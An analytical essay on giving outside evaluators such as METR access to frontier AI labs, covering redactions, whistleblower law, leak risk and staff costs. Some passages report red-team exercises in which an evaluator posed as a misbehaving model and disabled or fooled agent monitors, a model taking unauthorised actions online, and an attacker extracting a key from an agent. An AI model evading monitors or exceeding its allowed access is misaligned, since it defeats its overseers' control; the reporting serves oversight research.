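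Each step a reader builds on a bare conclusion makes the result less certain. Cotra tries to work out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress. In her account, progress comes from more training compute and from algorithmic improvements that get more out of each unit of compute. If each used to supply half of the progress, and compute is growing no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Finding those improvements takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and the computing power for experiments stays the same, finding improvements three times as fast takes 3², or nine, times the labour.

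Cotra allows for a range of four to nine, then guesses about ten, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas sooner. This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report. But the results vary widely across METR's range. If the overall pace is 1.3 times the old one, algorithms are improving 1.6 times as fast and labour has grown about 2.6 times. If the pace is 3 times the old one, algorithms are improving 5 times as fast and labour has grown 25 times. Anthropic withheld its estimates of algorithmic progress, which is the middle step of this calculation. Publishing them would probably have narrowed the range a great deal.

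The redactions also make it harder to tell whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. In its filing to go public, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks METR's report shows that it already has. She could be wrong even if METR is right about the doubling, because the threshold's baseline is the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much. METR instead compared the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when it warns that progress may have been unusually slow. An outsider with the intermediate measures could try other baselines.

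A second outside reader could reduce the need for trust without revealing anything to rivals. METR has filled this role for Anthropic's own reports. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about Claude Opus 4.6, METR read the unredacted text and discussed the redactions Anthropic had made for the public version. Another evaluator could read METR's unredacted assessment and say publicly whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusions and whether the redactions go further than Anthropic's stated reason requires.

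### Requests for the unredacted report

Legislators could be that second reader. On 27 November 2026, three weeks after METR published, a UK parliamentary committee asked for the unredacted report. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions gives it no strong ground to refuse, since the committee does not train frontier models. The main concern would be what the committee did with the report afterwards.

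British parliamentary committees can demand papers, but they have little power to enforce these demands against people and companies abroad. They can also publish what they receive. In 2018, a House of Commons committee obtained internal Facebook documents from an American businessman visiting London, and published many of them although a Californian court had sealed them. A lab aware of this case would probably want a promise of confidentiality first, or offer to let members read the report in a closed room. Either arrangement would help the committee make better policy, and its members could tell the public whether METR's summary was fair. They might find that hard to judge without technical advisers, who would also have to see the report.

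The US Congress has more power over an American company. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress should subpoena Anthropic. He would like members to see METR's full report and everything else Amodei and his company know about the pace of research. A subpoena would end Anthropic's control over who reads the evidence, though members of Congress would still have to decide how much of it to make public.

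Both routes are slow, and both depend on someone knowing there is a document to ask for. METR's description of the redactions was useful beyond the report itself because legislators could learn from it that the evidence existed, roughly what it covered and who had it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can also pass information to outsiders, but they take a greater risk than the evaluators they talk to. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni and their colleague Wang. TechCrunch reported that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with METR, and that they denied it.

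Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the three allegedly shared and what OpenAI had allowed them to share. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in setting those limits, because a lab could not keep any promise of confidentiality, including promises to its customers, if each employee could decide which secrets to give an evaluator. But Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, a job that required constantly explaining internal systems to outsiders. It can be hard to tell a helpful answer from a forbidden one, and in a dispute the employer is the first to decide whether an answer was allowed.

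Whatever the facts of the case, other employees are likely to conclude that they should say nothing when they are unsure whether they may answer an evaluator's question. Clear written rules would help. They could state, for example, that employees may discuss anything within the agreed scope of an investigation, and that the company will settle disputes about confidentiality with the evaluator, not the employee. The evaluator has already signed a non-disclosure agreement, so an answer that reveals slightly too much need not spread further.

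### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws protect some disclosures, but few of the kind that evaluators depend on. California's SB 53 covers employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish these employees for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's transparency rules. Nor may it use a contract to prevent such reports. Employees who have reasonable cause to believe what they report are protected even if they turn out to be wrong. Large developers must also offer an anonymous way to report these concerns inside the company.

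SB 53 protects employees who report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors, or colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The protection does not cover reports to outside evaluators, journalists or the public, so a safety researcher who warned METR about a dangerous internal model could not rely on this provision. Embedded evaluators probably cannot rely on it either, because they work for another organisation.

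US federal trade secret law is broader in one respect. It gives immunity from trade secret liability to any individual, employee or not, who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It also protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent.

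A legislature could close part of the gap by adding approved evaluators to the list of people employees can safely report concerns to. The evaluators could pass serious warnings to the authorities and keep trade secrets out of their public reports. Labs would object, correctly, that this lets staff bypass the limits they have negotiated with evaluators. But it would also stop a lab from using those limits to hide a catastrophic danger from evaluators it had invited to look for such dangers.

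Even a law of this kind would not make public what Anthropic removed from METR's report. The removed evidence is about fast research, which is legal, and whistleblower laws mostly cover violations and serious dangers. An employee who believed that the pace of research was a catastrophic risk might be able to report the figures to California's attorney general under SB 53, but not to the press.

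## Whether outside access makes theft and leaks more likely

Labs often cite the danger of leaks when they limit what outsiders may see, and each additional person with access adds some risk. How much depends partly on what could get out: model weights, algorithmic secrets, or data about customers and security weaknesses. It also depends on where the outsider works. An evaluator who uses the lab's laptop in the lab's office is one more person who could leak. If the evaluator also copies data to another organisation's servers, that organisation's staff could leak it or expose it by mistake.

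### Model weights

A lab can protect its weights by limiting how much data leaves its network and by letting very few people read the file that contains them. The research organisation RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts about protecting weights, points out that most people who use a model never need to read the file, because they can work through software that runs the model without letting them copy the weights. Evaluators can usually do the same. Even those who study a model's internal activity could send their analysis code to the lab's servers and get the results back, if the lab limits how much data the results contain.

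By 2024, RAND knew of one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. In both cases, the developer had given outsiders the weights. Meta shared its LLaMA model with researchers who applied for it, and someone posted the files online about a week after Meta announced it. The French developer Mistral blamed its leak on an employee of a customer with early access. These leaks are a good reason not to send weights to other organisations, but weak evidence against letting evaluators use a model that stays on the lab's servers.

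Stolen or shared login details are a more likely problem. In April 2026, a small group in a private online forum gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day the company announced a limited test release. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that did evaluations for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic had described Mythos as too dangerous to release. According to The Next Web, Anthropic found no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment.

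The group could use Mythos but did not have its weights. A lab can end this kind of access by cancelling the credentials, but it can do nothing about a stolen copy. Even so, strangers had used a restricted model because the lab had given an outside organisation access, which is what opponents of wider access fear.

### Algorithmic secrets

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's work from weights to unpublished methods. It cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Stolen weights give a thief one working model, whereas a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

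Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal important AI ideas. Experts at a workshop for the study worried most about those that exploit people, such as careless talk, bribery and planting a spy among job applicants. They said that even an idea as important as the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

An evaluator is one more person a spy could approach, and one who has worked at several labs would be an especially attractive target. If the same METR staff worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, one careless remark could reveal a method from one company to its main rival. METR could reduce this danger by using a separate team for each company.

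The most reliable protection is to show people only what they need for their work, because they can't leak what they haven't seen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this compartmentalisation and make it the central principle of their framework. Compartmentalisation conflicts with the best argument for employee-like access, which is that evaluators should be able to look around before they decide what to ask. A lab could compromise by giving evaluators free access to incident records, monitoring logs and descriptions of what training rewarded, and showing them algorithmic details only when a question requires it.

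The lab's AI tools can undermine such limits. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to most of the company's code may reveal restricted information to someone without permission to see it. If evaluators can use the assistant, the lab has to make sure it reads only what they are allowed to read.

### Customer data and security weaknesses

A limit on outgoing data that protects model weights does little to protect a customer's medical file, which may take up less space than a photograph. However, evaluators rarely need to know who the customer is, so the lab can remove names from a sample of conversations or let evaluators run a search that returns only the number of matches.

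The lab can restrict records of a security weakness to one or two evaluators until it has fixed the problem. It should also strictly limit copies, because any notes an evaluator keeps on an unfixed weakness could be stolen too.

Outside testers can also cause harm without leaking anything. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the three break-ins that Anthropic reported in July 2026 to a faulty setup in a third party's test environment. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the institute had deliberately given it internet access. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular, a company that tests models for AI labs, discusses an incident that involved several of its customers. Irregular had no evidence that anyone had breached customers' systems or leaked their data.

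The usual protections for visitors work better against some of these risks than others.

| Protection | Model weights | Algorithmic secrets | Customer data and security records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab-issued laptops, no personal devices | Keep copies off hardware the lab does not control | Make it harder to copy documents, but cannot stop people remembering them | Make it harder to copy files; someone could still photograph a screen |
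| Reading on site | Adds little if the weights never leave the servers | Prevents bulk copying and lets staff check notes | Works well for short, sensitive records |
| Access limited by role | Works well, since few evaluators need the file | Works best, but may hide problems from evaluators | Works well, especially with names removed |
| Logging | Reveals large transfers | Reveals who read a document, but not who repeated it | Reveals who opened which record |
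| Limits on outgoing data | Work very well | Hardly help | Protect whole databases, but not single records |

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report introduced five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each describes a system that can probably stop a certain class of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same attacker classes to algorithmic secrets but add security measures beyond those for model weights.

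| Level | Attackers | Resources for one operation | Some of the measures for algorithmic secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login; software that detects intrusions |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Access by role; centrally managed devices; sensitive research shared only with teams that need it |
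| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disloyal staff | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but start with access | No personal devices or removable drives; formal compartments; monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Two people present for the most sensitive material; checks on leaving; strict rules on travel and remote work |
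| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Isolated buildings; vetted staff; no remote work; living quarters on site |

RAND says only that a system at SL5, the top level, "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of these operations. A lab may choose different levels for different assets, such as SL4 for its weights and SL2 for its algorithms.

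Weights are easier to guard than ideas at every security level because a lab can keep them in a few places. Even at SL2, weights stay on servers and never go onto laptops. Researchers carry ideas in their heads and need them in their code, documents and conversations, so a lab has to restrict people much more if it wants to protect ideas as well as weights.

Embedded evaluators fit fairly easily into a lab at SL3. They can use its laptops, sign a non-disclosure agreement for each compartment and accept the same monitoring as employees. At SL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. A lab could put a different evaluator in each, but the team might then miss a problem that involves several compartments.

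An evaluator's own security also matters. If a lab protects a document at SL3 and emails it to an organisation at SL1, a professional hacker can steal it from that organisation. Few nonprofits could afford to defend themselves against a foreign intelligence service, so evaluators should read the most valuable material on the lab's equipment.

### Two security incidents at METR

The most direct evidence about an evaluator's security comes from a report that METR (2026) published on 31 August about two incidents at the organisation. METR divides its data into four categories:

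1. Published results.
2. Unpublished work on public models, and access keys for those models.
3. Output from private models or from models' hidden reasoning, and the keys that give access to them.
4. Highly sensitive facts about architectures, training, release dates or internal incidents.

To the best of METR's knowledge, the attackers got no data from the third or fourth category.

In March 2026, a METR researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server that held a key for public models. A fault in the app, which the researcher had used AI to write, silently switched off the login and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and got the key by asking an agent for it. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used credits worth about $600,000, which the model's developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally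 use so much AI, and the key had no spending limit.

In early May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps for access to frontier models. METR saw them use AI agents to look for weaknesses, try to log in with stolen passwords and send deceptive messages to staff. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query a database behind its public transcript viewer. The database should have held only material on public models, but it also contained some from the third category.

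The hackers tried this way in in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered how to exploit it. METR took the tool offline early in the attack, then put it back online a few days later without noticing the flaw. An independent security researcher eventually found the flaw, and METR paid a reward.

METR calls both incidents near-misses, which seems fair. Its separation of data worked in March, because the careless researcher had no access to sensitive models, but failed in May, when sensitive transcripts ended up in the wrong database. The March attacker was probably just searching for badly built websites that exposed AI keys, which puts the attack near the bottom of RAND's scale. An organisation that loses a key this way should not store secrets that a foreign government wants. But neither incident involved METR staff working inside a lab, and a lab that keeps its data on its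 own systems avoids both kinds of failure.

This is METR's own account, though its security consultant, Calif, confirmed the findings about the March incident. METR has since hired a security lead, moved its public applications to a separate environment and begun watching its keys for unusual use.

### How METR guards against slips

METR's confidentiality system, which it described in February 2026, is mainly meant to prevent accidental leaks in conversation or through badly set permissions. Staff label Slack channels and documents with one of six confidentiality levels. Each evaluation of an unreleased model has its own private copy of the code, which only the researchers working on that evaluation can access. Even colleagues who both know which company made a model use its codename, saying "playful-panda lab", for example.

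New METR employees practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations. The policy warns them not to bet on prediction markets about things they may know from work, and not to put secrets in the names of calendar events, which appear on screens outside meeting rooms. They should not even confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because people could then take a refusal to comment on another model as a sign that METR has access to it.

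METR employees log in with physical security keys or similar devices, and most services accept only computers METR has approved. METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses and reviews each one. It does not say how many entries the log has, though that number would help outsiders judge how well the system works. After the March incident exposed a weakness in the rules, METR clarified its policy on putting its data or keys on personal equipment.

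### Spies, leaks and job changes at the labs

The risk of leaks through outside evaluators has to be compared with the risk from a lab's own staff. In October 2026, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of secretly recording executives. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a conference room where executives often discussed unpublished research and strategy. Prosecutors say that cameras showed the engineer nearby on several dates, although he had no permission to attend meetings there. A court has yet to decide the case. Combs (2026), in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, reports that the engineer's lawyer looks forward to defending the case.

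If the allegation is true, he didn't need access to any files. A visiting evaluator could plant a recorder just as easily. On-site reading makes documents harder to copy, but it also brings another person into the building. Labs can reduce the risk by keeping visitors away from executive offices and regularly searching meeting rooms for recorders.

In January 2026 a jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets about Google's AI chips and data centres. He had pasted confidential material into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Company laptops are therefore not enough to protect secrets unless someone also monitors what leaves them. Outside hackers are a risk too. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that one had read an internal OpenAI forum the year before and stolen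 details of the company's technology.

Staff who change jobs create another risk. OpenAI alleges that a former employee sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts before returning to Apple (Stanciuc, *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*, 2026). Apple denies the claims and says its own review found no evidence for them (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee Sent 100+ Secret Device Files to Personal Accounts*, 2026). Researchers can also take a lot of knowledge to a rival without copying anything, and California, where many of the labs are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

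In most of these cases, the known or suspected culprit was an employee. This does not prove that evaluators are more trustworthy, because the labs have thousands of employees, while only a few dozen evaluators have had deep access, most of them for a few months at most. The Mythos case also came from an outside contractor. Still, a small team working under the same rules as the staff adds little to the existing risk, while sending secrets to another organisation with weaker security adds considerably more.

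### How other industries check sensitive sites

Companies in other industries regularly show inspectors things they would not show the public. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American systems for enforcing security standards, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals, health care and defence. Overseers in these systems use in-person inspections, desk audits, spot checks, company reports and automated monitoring.

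Defence contracting is probably the closest comparison, because contractors also have to protect information that people can remember. The US government shares classified information with private companies if they accept its security rules and report on their procedures to a government agency. AI labs could set similar rules for their evaluators, and share more with organisations that meet a higher standard. The payment card industry also set common security rules for shops and banks, because one careless business can expose everyone's customers.

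Inspections have not always worked well. Mitch and colleagues found that the number of investigators enforcing US health privacy rules fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while breaches and complaints increased. At one point there were only 60 investigators. Some scanning tools that check payment card security missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious problems received certificates. A government programme for chemical plants did not update its cybersecurity guidance for more than ten years.

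Overseers can also become targets. In January 2024, hackers broke into the online system where the US cybersecurity agency CISA kept security plans that the law required chemical plants to submit. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken anything. An AI regulator that collected unredacted reports from every lab would be an even more attractive target.

Mitch and colleagues had too little public data on security performance to say which system protects companies best. They did not measure whether inspectors cause leaks.

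### When outsiders find the weaknesses

Outside access can also make a lab more secure. PulseAugur's *METR red-teams Anthropic's agent monitoring systems, finds novel vulnerabilities* reports that Anthropic has since dealt with the weaknesses a METR researcher found in its monitoring systems during the three-week exercise in early 2026. Those weaknesses did not seriously undermine the company's earlier conclusions about risk. The exercise also produced examples of hidden attacks and a set of tests that Anthropic can use to improve its monitors. A stranger helped METR in a similar way by finding the hole in its transcript database.

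These weaknesses mostly concerned what an AI agent could do unnoticed, so fixing them would not necessarily stop a human thief. Mitch and colleagues describe a possible system that would address theft more directly. Government experts would try to break into an AI lab's systems and report how they did it.

No study so far measures the net effect of outside access on theft and leaks at AI labs. Such a study would have to compare the risk that outsiders add with the risk they remove by finding weaknesses. Suppose a lab has a 10% chance of a serious theft in a given year, and a team of evaluators adds half a percentage point. The team makes the lab safer overall if the weaknesses it finds reduce the original risk by more than a twentieth. At a better-protected lab with an original risk of 2%, the team would have to reduce that risk by more than a quarter.

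A team that looks for security weaknesses could plausibly make leaks less likely overall at a poorly protected lab. Evaluators who study only how a model behaves may find no such weaknesses. In that case, their work makes leaks slightly more likely and is worthwhile only if what they learn about the model justifies the risk.

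## What access costs in staff time, speed and frank discussion

Outside evaluators take up a lab's time even when nothing leaks. No lab has published how many hours its staff spend on an assessment, though people often say that assessments slow research down. The best evidence comes from METR's accounts of its work in 2026, which record weeks and tasks but not the labs' hours.

Those hours are getting more valuable. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, AI agents working interactively with Anthropic's staff put in six hours for every hour the employees worked. They conclude that human attention now limits what the agents get done. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person, and that the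 median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. An employee who spends an hour with an evaluator may therefore leave several agents idle, but can also ask an agent to find the documents the evaluator wants.

### Where the time goes

An assessment starts with a contract. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR hired the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) to help structure the exercise and negotiate the agreements. The report's lead writer described 18 weeks of work, which would have begun in mid-January if they ended with publication on 19 May. *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of the exercise, says the companies started supplying information in late February, so preparation, including the contracts, may have taken more than a month. Later assessments should need less negotiation, because both sides can reuse the terms.

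The lab then has to prepare data and accounts. Existing documents, which METR received among other material for its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, take little work to provide. New datasets take more, especially if the first delivery is incomplete, as it was in the Hugging Face investigation.

Answering written questions also takes more staff time than is apparent from the replies. Ajeya Cotra, who ran the *Frontier Risk Report* process, recalls that her contacts at the companies passed draft answers up the chain, where lawyers and communications staff reviewed them before METR received an official reply. This review takes the time of several people who know little about the subject, and it probably makes the answers less informative. If an engineer wrote that a monitor is unreliable and everyone knows it, a lawyer would be unlikely to approve the statement.

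After the evaluators write their report, the company reviews it again for redactions. In the four-company exercise this took most of April. The review of METR's November assessment of Anthropic was apparently much quicker, since METR finished work on 29 October and published a week later. But only one company had to approve that report, and some of the review may have happened earlier. A broad right to redact may also save time, because staff can remove a passage without arguing about it.

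Correcting a report in response to a review can create more work for the reviewer. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, Anthropic planned to change the section in response, so METR published two reviews, one of the original text and one of the expected revision. It promised a third if the final version differed in ways that mattered.

Labs would probably mind a delay to research or a release more than any of this. The *Frontier Risk Report* avoided one by assessing each company over a fixed period, so no product had to wait for it. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down reinforcement learning after the incidents of summer 2026, but Cotra notes that they did so to improve safety, not to accommodate visitors. Outside testing before a release could have a larger effect, since a lab that waits 20 working days for the results loses about a month.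 That could easily matter more to the lab than all the staff time. Evaluators who already work inside the lab can start while the model is still in training. The banking studies are somewhat reassuring, since banks under closer supervision grew as fast as others, but banks do not compete to release a new product every few months.

### What secrecy costs the evaluator

Much of the burden falls on the evaluator, because confidentiality makes ordinary work difficult. Cotra recalls that for months only a tiny group at METR could see and discuss everything that went into the *Frontier Risk Report*.

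The researcher who tested Anthropic's monitoring systems in early 2026 could not discuss the work with anyone at METR. For three weeks he kept a straight face in one-to-one meetings with his own manager to avoid revealing how the exercise was going. A manager normally helps a researcher decide which leads to drop, but his could not, even though Anthropic trusted METR enough to give one of METR's staff access.

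Secrecy also makes an evaluator more expensive to run. METR had to write four private reports as well as the public one, which ran to more than 300 pages. METR (2026) increased its spending on security after two incidents in the spring. It also hired operations and policy staff, including an experienced chief operating officer. METR takes no payment from the labs for its assessments, so donors bear these costs. METR's *Updates* reports around $71 million in new funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. Few other evaluators could raise that much, and a small university group might have to turn down access because it could not afford lawyers and security.

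### An estimate for one assessment

METR's work on the pace of research at Anthropic is a useful case for estimating staff time, because Bot Mutiny reports its length, the size of the team and the number of interviews. Two and a half people working 40 hours a week for 11 weeks would work 1,100 hours. Anthropic's hours are unknown, so the estimate below uses the reported 15 interviews and 11 weeks and assumes every other number.

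| Task for the lab | Assumption | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating the contract | 2 people, 30 hours each | 60 |
| Preparing data and accounts | 3 people, 40 hours each | 120 |
| Coordinating the visit | 1 person, half-time for 11 weeks | 220 |
| Answering written questions | 40 questions, 2 hours each | 80 |
| Interviews | 15 interviews, 2 hours each with preparation | 30 |
| Legal review, communications review and redaction | 5 people, 16 hours each | 80 |
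| Total | | 590 |

On these assumptions, the evaluators work almost twice as many hours as the lab's staff. Halving every figure except the one for interviews would reduce the lab's total to 310 hours, and doubling them would raise it to 1,150. At a lab with 1,000 employees, staff work 440,000 hours in 11 weeks, so even the higher total is less than 0.3% of their time.

The burden could still be noticeable if it falls on the wrong people. If the same five senior researchers supplied all the data, written answers and interviews, they would spend 230 of their combined 2,200 working hours on the assessment, or about a tenth of their time for almost three months. A lab can avoid much of this by giving the work to people who know the records but do not lead training runs, although evaluators will still want to question the leaders.

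If staff time is worth $300 to $1,000 an hour, 590 hours cost $177,000 to $590,000. Free use of models can be worth as much, as it was in the Hugging Face investigation, though running the models probably cost the lab less than that.

At least 140 of the 590 hours, those for the contract and the final review, are needed mainly because the material is secret. Publishing everything would save most of that time, but the lab might then spend more time answering outsiders who misread its code.

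Employee-like access would let evaluators see far more for about the same total hours as before. With their own accounts, they could look up many answers, which might cut the time for data and written questions from 200 hours to 50. But setting up and monitoring their permissions might take the lab another 100 hours, and the final review might double to 160 hours because the evaluators would see more secrets. The total would be 620 hours. The saving would grow over time if the same team stayed, because the lab would set up the team's accounts only once.

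### Whether people speak less freely when watched

A loss of frank discussion is harder to measure than staff time. Staff who know that an outsider reads their Slack channel may leave out doubts or move the discussion to a phone call. Evaluators would then see less, and so would colleagues who rely on the channel to learn what went wrong. No published study has measured this effect at an AI lab, but there is good evidence from other workplaces.

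In *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Ethan Bernstein studied a huge mobile phone factory in China whose open floor let managers see every production line. Students working undercover on the lines found that workers had invented faster methods but hid them when managers walked past, because explaining them was more trouble than it was worth. When Bernstein had curtains hung around some of the lines, their output rose by about 10 to 15%, and the improvement lasted for months.

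This supports the worry about watching people too closely, but it also supports embedding evaluators. The workers hid their tricks from bosses who had power over them, while the students who worked beside them learned about the tricks. Lab staff will know who the evaluators are, so they will be more guarded than the factory workers were with the students. They may still talk more openly to a colleague from METR than to an official who can fine the company.

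Evidence about written records comes from the US Federal Reserve. In 1993, most members of the committee that sets interest rates learned that the Fed had been keeping word-for-word transcripts of their meetings. The Fed then began publishing them with a five-year delay. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) found a similar move towards conformity, but also that less experienced members came better prepared and covered more topics. It concluded that the better preparation probably mattered more.

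The committee's members expected their words to be published eventually, so the comparison fits full publication better than access by a small team bound by confidentiality. It also concerns formal meetings, whereas much of a lab's internal work is discussed informally. Careful preparation adds little to a Slack conversation about a failed experiment, which may suffer a lot if people are afraid to suggest half-formed ideas.

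How frankly people speak seems to depend a great deal on who receives the information. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes to NASA instead of the aviation regulator. NASA removes their names, and the regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. The system has collected about two million reports since 1976. Evaluators could offer lab staff similar protection by keeping names out of their notes, but this would protect staff less if their employer could dismiss them for saying too much.

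Anthropic's staff are also used to having their messages read by machines. Wilmers and colleagues describe AI agents reading Slack conversations and scheduling meetings. Adding six human readers may change little for employees who already write with this in mind, though an evaluator is more likely than an agent to put their remarks in a public report.

### Whether labs avoid awkward research

Like full publication, weaker disclosure rules give developers a reason to avoid tests that might embarrass them. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR acknowledges that disclosure could encourage developers not to discover risks. One remedy in its proposal is to send some information only to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

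A lab that must publish how often its model deceives people could choose tests the model is likely to pass. Something similar happened in medicine after New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for individual heart surgeons and hospitals in the early 1990s. *Is More Information Better?* (2003), by David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and colleagues, found that doctors and hospitals responded by operating on healthier patients, and that sicker patients did worse.

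Embedded evaluators can counter this better than readers of a published score, because they can ask why the lab cancelled a test or run the test themselves. But they need broad enough access to notice that the test is missing.

### Faults found early

Access can also save a lab time by revealing problems before they cause harm. The METR researcher inside Anthropic posed as a misbehaving AI model and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR adds that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his notes and brainstorming. Anthropic therefore learned where its monitors were weak and why a current model, which has to do much of its planning in writing, would struggle to defeat them. This took only 120 hours of the evaluator's time, assuming a 40-hour week.

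OpenAI later hosted a similar exercise. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and METR reported in October that they found several new weaknesses. According to Bot Mutiny, the findings apply to the system as it was up to 21 July, and METR has not verified OpenAI's claim that it has fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use. Holding the exercise earlier might not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's monitors of model reasoning did not run on the tests that led to it.

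Even preparing data can help the lab. Anthropic found its fourth security incident while collecting transcripts for METR, so some of the hours in the estimate would have been worth spending anyway. A detailed public report can also save a rival from having to find the same weakness itself. Labs have tried sharing such evidence through a private programme, but Cotra writes that this is very difficult in practice.

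Whether an assessment saves staff time overall depends on how large a problem it prevents. Suppose an incident would occupy 20 employees for two weeks, or 1,600 hours. The 590-hour assessment saves time only if it lowers the chance of that incident by more than 37 percentage points, which is a lot to expect. If the incident would occupy 200 employees for two weeks, a reduction of four points is enough. This calculation leaves out harm to people outside the lab, so a lab that counts only its own hours will invite fewer evaluators than the public would want.

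## Secondment and the independence of people who work inside

Labs, governments and evaluators can also lend one another staff through secondments. A seconded person works at another organisation for a limited time but stays employed by their own. The host usually directs their daily work, and they return to their employer with new skills and contacts. This works well when two organisations want to learn from each other, but it is awkward when one has to check the other.

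### Evaluators and officials posted to labs

The six METR employees at Anthropic are secondees only in some respects. They work in Anthropic's offices, but METR pays them and they work on METR's assessments. Anthropic's redaction rights limit what they can tell the public, and METR's own confidentiality rules may stop them from telling colleagues. When the posting ends, they return to METR, which will probably want Anthropic to invite it back.

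The evaluators who spent three weeks attacking the monitoring systems at Anthropic, and later at OpenAI, did something closer to an ordinary secondment, because a lab's own security team might have done the same work. A lab wants to know about weaknesses in its monitoring, so an evaluator can do the job well and still please the host. That is much harder for someone who has to judge whether the lab has broken a promise.

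Accenture's evaluators have a more obvious conflict of interest. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is in charge of testing models and their safeguards and assessing the models' alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, though Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better. A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could easily survive losing one client, but a unit built around this contract might not. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, including Anthropic's models, so it has a second reason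 to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

A government agency could post an official to a lab on METR's terms, with the agency paying the salary and setting the questions. A statute or an agreement would have to specify what the official could report to the agency and whether the lab could offer the official a job afterwards. If the lab's managers set the official's work instead, the agency would gain expertise but no check on the lab. Testing a lab's models, as CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute do, does not require a posting. The UK institute also helps fund outside scrutiny; METR lists it among its donors.

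### Lab staff lent to governments

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) studied the opposite direction, moving outside experts into government, in *Building AI Surge Capacity* (November 2025). It interviewed people in government, industry, universities and nonprofits about how the US government could bring in AI experts within days or weeks of a crisis, such as the theft of a frontier model's weights. Most of the experts the government would need work elsewhere. Frontier labs employ hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security, while the government's teams are small and overextended.

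LawAI found three promising legal routes into government, each with a serious limitation. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the agency and the home employer can share the cost of a posting, but the Act excludes for-profit companies, including the frontier labs. An agency can appoint a lab employee as an expert or consultant, but that person may not do work that regular staff already do. "Schedule A" appointments allow a wider range of work but no cost-sharing, so a lab researcher would probably take a large pay cut. All three routinely take three to six months. Security clearance can take longer, and many clearances are open only to US citizens.

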